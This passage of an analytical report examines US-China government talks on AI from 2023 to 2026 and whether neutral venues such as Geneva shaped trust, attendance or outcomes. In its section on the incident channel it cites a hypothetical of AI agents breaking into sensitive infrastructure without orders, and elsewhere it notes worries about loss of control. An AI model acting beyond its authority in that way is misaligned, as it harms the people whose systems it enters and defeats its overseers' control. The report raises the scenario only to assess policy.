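Meetings in other places also suggest that timing mattered more than location. Deputy Secretary of State Wendy Sherman had a harsh reception in Tianjin in July 2021. In February 2023, two weeks after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, Blinken and Wang had an angry meeting in Munich. Meeting in a third country did not calm them, though Germany is an American ally and so was not perfectly neutral. Biden and Xi had a fairly cordial meeting near San Francisco that November.

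Sullivan and Wang revived the quiet format after the balloon dispute. They met in Vienna in May 2023, Malta in September and Bangkok in January 2024, for 8 to 12 hours each time. Neither government announced the Vienna or Malta meetings in advance.

Vienna is the neutral site most likely to have made a meeting possible. Blinken had called off a trip to Beijing because of the balloon and did not go until June, after Sullivan and Wang had met in Vienna. By the time the two men met in Malta, three members of Biden's cabinet had been to Beijing, so Malta was probably chosen for convenience and discretion. Sullivan and Wang met in Bangkok after the presidents' meeting in California, when relations had already improved, and discussed holding the AI talks that took place in Geneva that May.

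The third-country venues helped Sullivan and Wang talk at length in private. This probably made it easier to agree on the next meeting, although a closed guesthouse in either country might have worked as well. In August 2024, Sullivan went to Beijing and talked with Wang for two days. Throughout this period, China kept accusing the United States of containment, and the United States kept tightening its chip controls.

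### The trade rounds of 2025 and 2026

The trade talks of 2025 and 2026 are a better comparison because the same two people led them, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng. National Herald's *US, China begin trade talks in Paris ahead of possible Trump–Xi summit* lists five cities where the talks were held in 2025. Three more in-person meetings had taken place by September 2026.

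| Date | Place | Main result or purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 10–11 May 2025 | Geneva | 90-day truce; most new tariffs suspended or removed |
| 9–10 June 2025 | London | Framework for carrying out the Geneva truce |
| 28–29 July 2025 | Stockholm | Groundwork for extending the truce |
| 14–15 September 2025 | Madrid | Framework for the sale of TikTok's American business |
| 25–26 October 2025 | Kuala Lumpur | Outline of the deal Trump and Xi made in Busan |
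| March 2026 | Paris | Preparation for Trump's visit to Beijing |
| 13 May 2026 | Incheon airport, near Seoul | Final preparation for the same visit |
| 20 September 2026 | New York | Preparation for Xi's visit to Washington; plan for an AI dialogue |

Before the Geneva round, American tariffs on most Chinese goods stood at 145% and Chinese tariffs on American goods at 125%. Each government said the other had asked for the talks. A trip to the other side's capital is awkward when neither government wants to look like the one asking, so the two teams may well have met sooner in Geneva than they would have in Washington or Beijing. The two governments agreed there to cut the rates to 30% and 10%. The choice of Geneva probably does not explain the cuts, because both economies were suffering and both governments needed a way out of the dispute.

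The case that neutral ground was necessary is weaker for the later rounds. Li Chenggang, He Lifeng's chief negotiator, went to Washington for talks in August 2025, between the Stockholm and Madrid rounds, so third countries were no longer the only possible places to meet. The hosts also varied in neutrality. China attended talks in Britain and Spain, which are American allies in NATO. It also attended the Paris round at the headquarters of the OECD, a club of mostly wealthy democracies to which China does not belong, according to The Straits Times' *US, China economic chiefs meet in Paris* (2026).

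At Incheon, the two teams met for about three hours in an airport VIP area, hours before Trump landed in Beijing, according to The Straits Times' *US, China trade chiefs hold ‘candid, constructive’ talks ahead of Trump-Xi summit*. South Korea gained something from hosting, since Bessent and He each met President Lee Jae Myung before the talks. The New York round lasted about eight hours at JPMorgan Chase's headquarters, according to eNCA's *US seeks 'AI dialogue' with China* (2026).

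The Chinese readouts give no reason to think that the location of the talks affected trust. Chinese state media called the Incheon talks "candid, in-depth and constructive", according to Anadolu's *Top Chinese, US trade negotiators hold constructive exchanges ahead of Trump visit* (2026). They used the same words for the talks in New York. Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier holds video call with U.S. treasury secretary, trade representative* (2026) used them for a call on 6 November, which had no venue. These are stock phrases, so they are weak evidence of what He and his colleagues thought.

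### Third countries first, home ground later

The table may suggest that rivals meet in third countries while they are hostile and visit each other once relations settle. All five rounds in 2025 were in third countries. The first round in either the US or China came in September 2026, after Trump had been to Beijing and four days before he received Xi at the White House.

The order fits, but the explanation is less convincing. Paris and Incheon came after the October 2025 truce, when the worst of the trade war was over. But relations had not really settled by the New York round. Rao (2026), in *Top US and China trade officials hold talks*, wrote that the rhetoric had been largely conciliatory but "the reality has been harsher". American officials were accusing Chinese companies of copying American AI models, and Beijing was threatening to retaliate if Washington acted against those companies.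 The Shenzhen summit in November was warmer still, though it came three days after new chip restrictions.

The older cases also don't fit the pattern of meeting on home ground only once relations have settled. The 2021 Anchorage talks were held on US soil and were hostile. Kissinger went to Beijing in 1971, before relations had settled, and his visit helped to settle them.

The presidents' calendar explains the recent venues at least as well. The negotiators met in Kuala Lumpur, where Trump was attending a regional summit, just before he met Xi in Busan. Incheon is a short flight from Beijing, and New York is close to Washington. Once the presidents had agreed to visit each other, their negotiators met wherever it was convenient to finish the preparations. Third countries were probably most useful earlier, when no such visit was being prepared and a trip to the other capital would have been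 significant in itself. This reading is plausible, but eight rounds are too few to establish it.

### How AI entered the economic talks

The official AI channel of 2026 grew out of these trade talks. Four days before the New York round, Curi and Caputo (2026) reported in *Scoop* that Bessent was open to discussing "shared risks" from AI that weekend. After the meeting, he announced that the two sides would set up a "US-China AI dialogue". The United States had proposed that each government notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security. The two sides launched the dialogue at the White House summit later that week, according to ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026).

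Diplomats and security officials led the AI talks of May 2024, but the economic team has handled the subject since New York. Head Topics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026) reported that in a speech on 10 November, Bessent described the dialogue alongside new boards for trade and investment. He also announced the presidents' agreement on military AI after Shenzhen.

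The two governments were meeting in an American bank's offices in Manhattan when they agreed to create their main AI channel. Neutral ground was not necessary by then, since He came to Manhattan and brought Li. The earlier rounds in Geneva and elsewhere may still have helped by giving Bessent and He 16 months of practice with each other.

Combining trade and AI might have let the Chinese bargain over chips and safety together, but the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said export controls were not on the agenda for the AI discussion, according to The Business Times' *Bessent hails ‘very successful’ China talks on AI, trade*. The Hungarian outlet Infostart, citing Reuters, reported that the two sides did not discuss the controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment. In Geneva in 1955, the Chinese had at least proposed discussing the embargo, though the Americans refused. On the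 November video call, He's side expressed "serious concern" over recent US economic and trade restrictions, while the US Treasury said it had pressed him to carry out the Busan deal, as The Korea Times' *US urged Beijing to implement commitments of Busan trade deal, Treasury says* (2026) reported.

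## The government talks in Geneva in May 2024

The United States and China have held official talks devoted to AI risk on neutral ground once, in Geneva on 14 May 2024. China later announced a second round, but it never took place. The Geneva meeting is the most direct test of a neutral venue. The two governments ran it themselves, so it did not test the use of a neutral convener.

### Who met, and why in Geneva

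Biden and Xi affirmed at Woodside in November 2023 that government experts should meet to address the risks of advanced AI, according to the White House. Arranging that meeting took six months. Sullivan scheduled it with the Chinese in Bangkok in January, according to Swissinfo's *Geneva to host US-China talks on the risks of AI*. Blinken and Wang Yi then agreed to it in Beijing in April, according to a Reuters article carried by TechCentral.

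Tarun Chhabra and Seth Center led the US delegation. Chhabra was the senior director for technology and national security at the White House, and Center was the State Department's acting special envoy for critical and emerging technology. They brought officials from the White House, the State Department and the Commerce Department.

Yang Tao, who ran the Chinese Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese delegation. According to Geopolitechs' translation of the Chinese readout, the delegation also included people from the science ministry, the state planning commission, the internet regulator, the industry ministry and the Communist Party's central foreign affairs office.

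Neither government's readout gives a reason for choosing Geneva. Swissinfo's report, published before the meeting, doesn't give one either, and it mentions no Swiss role in the arrangements. A plausible guess is that the two governments chose Geneva out of habit, since Sullivan and Wang had been meeting in third countries for a year. Yang, Center and Chhabra chaired the meeting together, so Switzerland seems to have been only the host.

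### Two agendas

The two governments described the meeting differently before it began. Radio Free Asia's *US, Chinese officials head to Geneva for AI talks* (2024) reported that a senior American official said it would be about risk and safety, with an emphasis on advanced systems. Han (2024), in *Beijing, Washington to hold first high-level talks on 'risks'*, reported that the two sides would also discuss what each meant by "risk" and "safety", and that the Americans expected no joint statement.

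The Chinese Foreign Ministry gave a longer list of subjects, which it said both sides had agreed to. Its notice, in Xinhua's *China, U.S. to hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024), listed the technological risks of AI, global governance and "other issues of respective concern". The last item is vague enough to include chips.

American officials had already ruled out bargaining over chips. One told reporters that "our technology protection policies are not up for negotiation" and that the talks would not promote technical collaboration or joint work on frontier research, according to TechCentral. The official also said the United States would raise concerns about how China was deploying AI in civilian, military and national security sectors.

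This position was reasonable for a meeting meant for exchanging views, but it left the Chinese delegation with little to gain. China-US Focus' *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (2024) reported, without giving a source, that the Chinese representatives proposed joint research projects and asked for looser limits on technology transfer. If this is right, the Americans had publicly refused both requests before the meeting.

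### The two readouts

The readouts differed most on global rules and on what each government complained about.

| | American readout | Chinese readout |
|---|---|---|
| Tone | "Candid and constructive" | In-depth, professional and constructive |
| AI risk | The two sides compared approaches to safety and risk management | The two sides compared views on risks, governance and using AI for economic and social development |
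| Global rules | Build consensus on safe, secure and trustworthy AI | Give the United Nations the leading role |
| Complaint | Misuse of AI, "including by the PRC" | American "restrictions and pressure" on AI |
| Next step | Keep lines of communication open | Carry out what the presidents agreed near San Francisco |

Each government's readout omits the other's complaint, so someone who read only one would think only one side had a grievance. The American readout does not mention chips or export controls, and the Chinese readout does not mention misuse.

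The White House did not explain what it meant by misuse. Its spokesperson, Adrienne Watson, gave no examples and named no culprit other than China, according to SecurityWeek's *In First AI Dialogue, US Cites 'Misuse' of AI by China*. The briefing before the talks suggests that she meant military and security uses.

The Chinese complaint was more specific. CGTN's *China, U.S. hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024), the English report on the Chinese government's website, has "repression" where the translation above has "pressure".

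The Chinese readout and the recollections of four people who were in the room leave little doubt that Chinese officials made the containment complaint in Geneva itself. The readout alone is weaker evidence, because Yang's own department published it on its WeChat blog and may have been writing mostly for readers at home. But the four people told the Los Angeles Times, for *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), that the Chinese delegates dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned to export controls, which Beijing saw as another attempt to hold China back. The newspaper does not say which delegation the four belonged to, though their disappointment suggests they were American.

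### Why the meeting went badly

Ryan Hass, a former US official who takes part in the dialogue with Tsinghua, told Brookings that the meeting was "shambolic" and "diplomatically unprepared". He said the two sides arrived with different expectations about the agenda and the outcome, and should agree on both before they try again.

Hass does not say that he was there, but the two advance notices support his account. So does Center, who said in an NPR interview, published as WVIA's *How the last U.S.-China talks on AI could inform this week's summit* (2026), that the delegations had met "to try and frame an agenda". Diplomats usually do at least some of that work beforehand. Sullivan and Blinken had both discussed the meeting with the Chinese, but the two sides seem to have agreed to meet without agreeing on the purpose.

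Center puts more of the blame on China. He said the Americans took the mandate seriously, while the Chinese were "professional and courteous" but "decided to play for geopolitical advantage". He knows more than Hass about what happened, but he was also one of the two people responsible for the American side of the talks.

Another common explanation is that China sent the wrong people. Singer's *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (2026) says that the United States brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks in detail, while China brought foreign policy experts who wanted export controls lifted. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* gives much the same account. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* reports that some on the American side complained privately that the Chinese delegation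 had too many diplomats and general policy officials.

The delegation lists only partly support the American complaint. Four of the six Chinese bodies deal with science, planning, the internet or industry. But the lists name agencies, not individuals, and a science ministry can easily send someone from its international office who knows little about AI models. The choice of leaders is better evidence for the complaint. Center and Chhabra both worked on technology, whereas Yang worked on relations with the United States. Beijing apparently treated the meeting as another part of that relationship, in which chips were a major dispute. The American delegation also included officials from the Commerce Department, which runs the chip controls, so Yang's team may have thought it natural to raise the controls.

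It is less clear why the Chinese delegates brushed aside the American worries. Sullivan told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese regard any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap". He also said they were less preoccupied than Americans with artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could do any intellectual work a person can, and so found loss of control "a bit abstract". In the Council on Foreign Relations' view, Beijing uses safety talks as a tactic to close the gap with American AI. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and took part in the talks, doubts that the Chinese were as uninterested in general intelligence, or as ignorant of its risks, as they claimed.

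A neutral host might conceivably ease the fear of a trap, but it would not help with a delegate who thought runaway AI was far-fetched, or one who had come to bargain over chips. All of these explanations come from Americans, and the Chinese delegates may have had a mixture of motives.

The chip dispute was also getting worse as Yang's delegation discussed the safety of advanced AI models with the US government. Reuters had reported that the Biden administration planned to restrict Chinese access to the most advanced American models, and RSIS noted that Washington was also considering limits on cloud computing.

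The mismatch in expectations is the best supported of these explanations, because both governments published their versions of the agenda before there was a failure to explain. But better preparation would not have ended the dispute over chips. According to Singer, the United States rejected a "chips for safety" deal in 2024 that would have eased export controls in return for Chinese safety commitments, and he thinks it should reject such a deal again. Better preparation might still have limited the discussion of chips to part of the day and left the rest for AI risk.

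### The case for a useful first contact

Some observers thought the talks were worthwhile. RSIS argued that they set a precedent, and that meeting at all was a good sign when relations were so tense. Both governments had aimed low, so the lack of an agreement was not a failure by their own standard. In the state-run China Daily, Xu and Yang's *Talks open window for cooperation* (2024) cited experts who welcomed a new platform for the two countries to learn from each other's experience of governing AI. The Chinese scholar Peng Nian called the first round "a good beginning" in *China, U.S. Should Get Together on AI* (2024).

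These endorsements are fairly weak because Chinese state media had a reason to present the talks as a success. Even so, Global Times' *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* (2024) has a complaint about American "hegemony" in its subheading.

Remarks by Nathaniel Fick, the US ambassador for cyberspace and digital policy, are perhaps more telling. In June 2024 he said Washington was interested in continuing the talks. China-US Focus reported his suggestion that the two governments could exchange information on how they were aligning frontier systems with human values. Fick may have been polite, but he seemed to see some value in the talks.

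Many of the harshest American judgments of the meeting date from 2026, when the critics were also arguing about how to run the next talks. Hass wanted more preparation, and Center wanted lower expectations and a way to verify whatever China agreed to. Both may have remembered the meeting accurately, but each drew the lesson that supported his advice. An early commentary in Project Syndicate was also critical. It said the talks had made it "painfully clear" that no grand bargain was near, and expressed more hope for unofficial channels.

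Helen Toner, an analyst at Georgetown University, told the Associated Press at the time that the real test would be whether the talks continued. SecurityWeek carried the AP report.

### The missing second round

The Geneva talks failed by that measure. Sullivan and Wang discussed AI again outside Beijing on 27 and 28 August 2024. According to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Wang Yi and U.S. National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan Hold Strategic Communication* (2024), they agreed to hold a second round of the AI talks "at an appropriate time". The White House's *Readout of National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan's Meeting* (2024) mentions progress and "next steps" on AI safety and risk, but no second round.

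The phrase "at an appropriate time" sets no date. Still, it is a little surprising that the Chinese publicly mentioned a second round and the Americans did not, if the Chinese had refused to take the first one seriously. Beijing may have valued the talks as a place to complain about chips, or it may have wanted to look cooperative.

Biden left office in January 2025 without another round of talks. Neither Sullivan nor Center, in his 2026 interview, describes a decision to cancel the talks, so they more likely lapsed. Many on the American side had been dissatisfied with the first meeting, according to Geopolitechs, and a few months later the United States gathered government AI safety institutes in San Francisco without inviting China. The presidential election in November then left Biden's officials with very little time.

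After Biden and Xi agreed in Lima that month to keep AI out of the command of nuclear weapons, Sullivan urged Trump's incoming team to resume the dialogue, but he recalled that "they didn't seem particularly interested". RSIS had warned in May that a Trump administration might suspend the talks.

### What difference Geneva made

The meeting probably did not depend on being held in Geneva. The presidents had already ordered it, and neither government's account mentions a declined invitation. Blinken was in Beijing when he and Wang agreed to hold the meeting, and Sullivan went there in August, so American officials were plainly able to visit China in those months. Geneva may have spared one side the awkwardness of travelling to the other's capital for a first meeting, but there is no evidence that either would have refused.

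The choice of Geneva also does not seem to have affected who attended. Each government picked its own officials, and the Chinese technical experts whom the Americans had wanted to meet did not come. The location might have mattered more if the delegations had included outside scientists, who can have more trouble getting visas.

The two sides agreed on almost nothing except that AI brings both opportunities and risks. American officials had said in advance that they expected no "deliverables", so the venue had little chance to improve the terms and is not to blame for the lack of results.

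The August meeting offers a rough comparison for the question of trust. Wang, hosting in China, urged Sullivan to end the "suppression" of China in trade, science and technology, which was essentially the same complaint Yang's delegation had made in Switzerland. Neither meeting shows what the Chinese privately believed. The talks on AI might have been angrier in Washington, but nobody held the same talks elsewhere to compare. Still, meeting in a neutral city did not keep the complaint out of talks about AI risk.

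Center came away doubting China's motives and still doubts them, but he thinks China has changed since 2024. He told NPR that more Chinese researchers now take the risks seriously and that the country's leaders speak about them a little more openly. He also thinks China is more confident because it has several capable models of its own. None of these changes depended on where the two governments had met.

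A neutral convener might have helped more than a neutral venue alone. It could have asked each delegation for its agenda beforehand and learned that one wanted to discuss chips while the other refused to negotiate over them. A later proposal, *US-China Strategic AI Dialogue (SAID) Proposal*, calls for quarterly talks led by Bessent and He Lifeng in a neutral country, preferably Switzerland. Bill, who writes the newsletter Sinocism, drafted it with an AI called Astra. It lists subjects for the first agenda, including nuclear command, biological catastrophe and notification of AI incidents. Agreeing on an agenda in advance would address the problem Hass identified, and the two governments could do that without going to Switzerland.

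## AI commitments made at leaders' meetings

The government talks in Geneva took place because Biden and Xi had ordered them at Woodside. Four later meetings between the two countries' presidents have also produced AI commitments. Nobody chose the location of any of these five meetings for its neutrality.

At Woodside, Lima and Shenzhen, the presidents met on the sidelines of the yearly summit of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC), a group of 21 Pacific economies, which both were already attending. Their 2026 meetings in Beijing and Washington were state visits, for which one president travels mainly to see the other. The distinction is not always clear. Trump invited Xi for 24 September, which coincided with the UN General Assembly, according to *Unpacking President Trump’s Visit to China* (2026) by CSIS, a Washington think tank. In Shenzhen, Xi met Trump at the airport,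 which he had not done for any foreign leader since taking power in 2012, though the Straits Times noted that this was still not a formal state visit.

| Meeting | Occasion | Undertaking on AI | Form | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woodside, November 2023 | APEC sidelines | Government talks on the risks of advanced AI | Separate readouts | Geneva talks six months later |
| Lima, November 2024 | APEC sidelines | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | Same point in both readouts | No official AI talks until September 2026 |
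| Beijing, May 2026 | State visit | A dialogue between the governments on AI | Chinese spokesman's later remark | First session in New York in September |
| Washington, September 2026 | State visit | The AI dialogue and a channel for AI incidents | Parallel written statements | Second session reportedly set for 27 November |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | APEC sidelines | Human involvement in military decisions | Bessent's television interview | No public explanation of how it would work |

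### Woodside and Lima

At Woodside, the presidents promised only that their governments would talk about the risks and safety of advanced AI. They left open what the talks should produce and who should attend. The delegations could therefore arrive in Geneva with different agendas and both claim to be doing what the presidents wanted.

In Lima, about two months before Biden left office, he and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments published the point, so either could later cite it to the other. It is the most precise of the five undertakings because it concerns a single decision and specifies who must make it.

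The commitment that humans will make the decision to launch a strike covers very little. If an AI system wrongly reported incoming missiles and a president then ordered a strike, the country would still have kept the commitment, because a human made the decision. The two governments also did not agree on a way to check compliance. There is no public sign that either wanted to let a machine decide, so they probably had to give up little, which may be why they could agree. Unofficial groups had worked on the subject beforehand.

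### From Beijing to Washington

Trump visited China from 13 to 15 May 2026. The AI commitment became public on 19 May, when Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun answered a question at a press briefing. He said the presidents had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI between the two governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

AI does not seem to have been a large part of the summit. CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* described AI as "lightly" discussed and noted that neither side's readout explicitly mentioned the competition over technology. The presidents also created a Board of Trade for "non-sensitive goods", and the Council on Foreign Relations pointed out that this phrase seemed to exclude AI and advanced chips.

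The invitation for September gave officials a deadline. By July they were planning to hold AI talks before Xi arrived, according to Reuters reporting cited in Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). Bessent and He Lifeng held the talks during the trade round in New York, four days before the presidents met. China's Commerce Ministry called them the first dialogue on AI under the trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Beijing had also called the 2024 Geneva talks a first meeting. Because the New York talks took place before the presidents announced the dialogue, both governments then wrote of its "next" meeting.

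After the Washington summit, the White House said in a fact sheet that the two countries had established a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", would hold the next exchange by November, and would set up a communication channel for incidents (quoted in The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, 2026). The Chinese version, in Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), lists the same points in the same order. The two versions differ mainly in what they call the technology, whereas the Geneva readouts differed on almost everything. Officials had probably settled the wording together, and the New York round gave them a clear opportunity to do so.

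The commitments have less substance than the matching texts suggest, since two governments can exchange views for years without changing what either does. The Associated Press reported no major breakthroughs and called China's one-page statement light on details (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026).

Xi also told Trump at the White House that the two countries should develop their own strengths instead of guarding against each other, and that they could work together to prevent the misuse of AI, according to 俄罗斯卫星通讯社's *白宫：中美两国元首同意将相关新兴技术称为“超级智能”，而非“人工智能”* (2026), a report by the Chinese service of Russia's Sputnik agency. In Geneva, the Americans had complained of Chinese misuse and the Chinese of American restrictions. In this account, Xi raised both restrictions and misuse without accusing anyone.

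### "Super intelligence"

The White House said the presidents had also agreed to use the term "super intelligence", or SI, instead of "artificial intelligence". Trump thinks "artificial" makes the intelligence sound fake. He wrote on social media that Xi "seemed to like" the new name, but China has not confirmed this, according to NDTV Profit's *China-US AI Talks*.

When reporters asked about the U.S. choice of term for artificial intelligence, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson said that China respected it and that the parties could "seek consensus" as the technology developed, according to Xinhua's *China respects U.S. choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026). The reply implies that they have not yet agreed on a term, and Chinese statements have kept the old one.

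The name could cause confusion because researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people. VOA, a US government-funded broadcaster, used "SI" for AI in general in a report on the Shenzhen meeting, but also quoted Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, on the prospect of a superintelligence "1000x smarter" than humans. If a channel for "SI incidents" covered only systems like the one Wang describes, neither government would have anything to report today. The White House plainly means AI in general, so the two governments probably have the same systems in mind, but they would need to put this in writing.

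### The incident channel

The incident channel is the most practical measure the presidents have agreed on. Bessent said on 10 November that it would let either side promptly warn the other of a serious incident involving AI, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Christopher LaRoche, a researcher writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, gave the example of AI agents that break into sensitive Chinese or American infrastructure without orders. He wrote that it is unclear how one government would assure the other that such a break-in was not a deliberate attack.

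A channel would let a government send that assurance faster, but it might not make the assurance easier to believe, because a government that had ordered the attack could send the same message. The receiving government would want something harder to fake, such as technical records or help in stopping the agents, and the two sides would have to agree beforehand on what to share. In a case like the OpenAI one, the company would also have to tell its government about the incident before that government could warn anybody.

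Stephen Wu, who runs an investment fund, asked how the text would define an "incident" and "who sits at each end". He told AFP, in comments carried by The Straits Times, that a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion and a market crash might all count as incidents. Neither question had a public answer by the time of the Shenzhen meeting, and The Straits Times still described the channel's scope and operation as unclear afterwards.

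### What the presidents agreed in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met on 19 November at a state guesthouse. According to Global Times (2026), which relied on Xinhua, Xi said that the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination to guard against the safety risks of AI and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". The Chinese account also said that both sides promised more cooperation on AI, according to Bloomberg's report in The Straits Times, *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. The statement on human control was Xi's own proposal, and it concerned AI in general, not weapons.

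The next day, Bessent was more specific. He told CNBC the presidents had agreed that people must be "involved in any military decisions" AI makes, and that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". Later in the interview, he said both sides agreed that no major military operation should be launched without human involvement. The Straits Times reported the remarks in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

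These statements would have different effects. If a general ordered an attack and a swarm of drones then chose its own targets, the swarm would be acceptable under Bessent's last version, because a human was involved in launching the operation. It would break the first version, which covers "any" military decision that AI makes. Under his middle version, the answer would depend on whether choosing a target counts as a "major" action. "Involved" is also a weak word, since it could describe an officer who approves whatever the machine recommends.

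VOA reported that the military agreement was not in any written statement released after the talks. The US government had not yet published its own account when Bloomberg's report appeared, and it is unclear whether it did later. If it did, VOA's report implies that the account left out the agreement. VOA's report is fairly good evidence, because VOA had no obvious reason to play down an achievement of the administration that funds it.

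Trump's own descriptions don't settle what he and Xi agreed. *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026), a repost of an Epoch Times article, reports that he spoke of "joint guardrails" at the White House on 20 November and told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes". The newspaper asked the White House about the agreement but had no reply by publication. More than a week after the meeting, neither side had explained how the agreement would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

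The presidents may have agreed on this aloud but one of them did not want it in writing, or Bessent may have turned Xi's general remark about human control into a military promise. Bessent was sitting beside Trump, so he knew what was said, but he was also presenting the agreement as a major achievement of the trip. The public evidence does not strongly favour either explanation.

The Shenzhen agreement would cover far more than the Lima one and would probably require both countries to give up more. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's military wants to use AI to decide faster than its adversaries. US Secretary of War Pete Hegseth had announced plans in September for an Autonomous Warfare Command. Each government therefore has a reason to avoid a precise text. Liao supported the principle but wanted clear rules on which decisions must stay with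 humans, because commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations.

### A second session in November?

The "next exchange" promised for November could have meant the presidents' meeting, as The Korea Times interpreted it, but the two sides were also preparing a working session. The Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that they had confirmed 27 November for the next meeting of the AI dialogue. Their teams had been discussing the agenda, participants and subjects in person and online.

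It is unclear whether this session took place. If it did, neither government seems to have publicised the result. A postponement alone would not mean much, but the White House and the Chinese Foreign Ministry had both publicly committed to November, and the session would have been officials' first chance to work on what Bessent had announced or to learn that they understood it differently.

The talks seem at least to have been better prepared than those in 2024. But Xinhua's readout of He and Bessent's 6 November video call does not mention AI, only the presidents' earlier agreements and economic matters.

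### Why leaders' meetings produce commitments

A scheduled meeting between the presidents forces officials to prepare. The second round of the Geneva talks was never scheduled and never took place. In 2026, officials knew Xi would be in Washington on 24 September, and they held the AI talks on 20 September. The deadline may produce only a sentence that both presidents can announce, but even that requires some contact between the two governments.

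Presidents can also overrule their ministries. The American delegation in Geneva had no authority to bargain over chips, but Trump could change the chip rules. When asked about his differences with the commerce secretary over those rules, Bessent told CNBC that officials were "all committed to following President Trump's instructions". Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, told Bloomberg that "Trump is Xi's best option" because divisions within the administration were driving the latest restrictions. But Trump had let those restrictions go ahead three days before Shenzhen. Two of the people beside him there were Bessent and Secretary of State Marco Rubio, whose departments had helped draft the restrictions.

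Meeting on the sidelines of a summit also means that neither president has to make a special trip. The Woodside meeting came nine months after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. A trip by Xi just to see Biden might have looked like a concession, but APEC gave him an ordinary reason to come. Biden was about to leave office when they met in Lima, and it is hard to imagine either man crossing the Pacific just for that meeting.

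The host matters much less. The United States hosted APEC in 2023, Peru in 2024 and China in 2026, and the presidents discussed AI each time. Peru, the only third country among them, gave the presidents an occasion to meet, but there is no sign that it had any part in producing the sentence on nuclear weapons.

### Why the commitments are weak

Presidents have little time for detail. The Straits Times put the Shenzhen meeting at about an hour, although Bloomberg described an afternoon of discussions that ran into an unplanned lunch. Either way, they also had to discuss trade, Taiwan, drugs, Iran and American farm exports. Somebody with technical and military knowledge would have to define "major military action", and nobody seems to have done so before Bessent announced the agreement.

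The US and Chinese militaries' working group on crisis communication met in Washington for the fourth time on 2 and 3 November, according to Global Times' *Chinese and US defense establishments maintain coordination on dialogues at different levels* (2026). In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, officers from the two militaries also met in Shanghai to discuss safety at sea and in the air. They reviewed a year of experience with the rules for encounters between their ships and aircraft and agreed on an agenda for 2027, according to Global Times' *China, US militaries hold working group meeting* (2026). The AI dialogue, by contrast, has no rules to review and, as far as is known, no agreed agenda for next year. The militaries made this progress while meeting in each other's countries, so the lack of a neutral city is not what holds the AI dialogue back.

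The commitments also depend on the personal relationship between Trump and Xi. Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that they would "never have a problem" while they were both in charge. Trump has two years left in office, and his successor may feel as little bound by an unwritten understanding as Trump's team felt by Biden's Geneva talks. Congress could upset the relationship sooner. William Yang of the International Crisis Group told Bloomberg that Democrats were signalling a harder push for chip controls once the new Congress met in January.

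Sun Chenghao, who works at the same Tsinghua center as Xiao, told The Straits Times that frequent summits are worthwhile if they leave behind institutions that can handle more disputes without the presidents. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, was more hopeful after the Washington summit. He told the Associated Press that the emphasis on working-level talks and crisis management suggested an effort to make stability last. Both men want officials to take over from the presidents, but this had barely begun in AI.

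### What difference the venues made

The APEC summits probably helped the Woodside and Lima meetings happen when they did. Woodside is in the United States, so the effect came from the shared occasion rather than a neutral host. The effect was weaker in Shenzhen, because Trump and Xi had already visited each other that year and might well have found another date to meet.

The venue had little visible effect on who attended. Presidents do not have trouble getting visas, and they bring ministers and aides wherever they meet. None of the five meetings is known to have brought the two countries' AI scientists together. A neutral city would not have changed this unless the governments had also invited the scientists.

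Whether the venue was neutral does not explain the wording either. The Lima meeting, held in a third country, led to a point that both governments published. So did the Washington meeting, held on one side's home ground, while the Shenzhen meeting led only to the disputed oral agreement. Preparation explains the difference better than location does. The presidents could announce the dialogue in Washington because their officials had already held its first session, but no one has described similar work on the military agreement before Shenzhen. Other explanations are possible, since these are only five meetings, two with Biden and three with Trump.

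There is also no good evidence that any of these meetings reduced China's suspicion that the United States wants to contain it. Before the Washington summit, Chinese state media and commentators said that the Americans wanted AI talks because they feared China was getting ahead, and that Washington would tighten its controls anyway, according to Asia Times (2026). Washington did tighten them in November with a new chip rule. On the day the rule appeared, a reporter asked Foreign Ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning about an American agreement with nine countries on AI supply chains, and she objected to drawing ideological lines and forming "closed and exclusive" circles (曾, 2026, *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通*, in Chinese).

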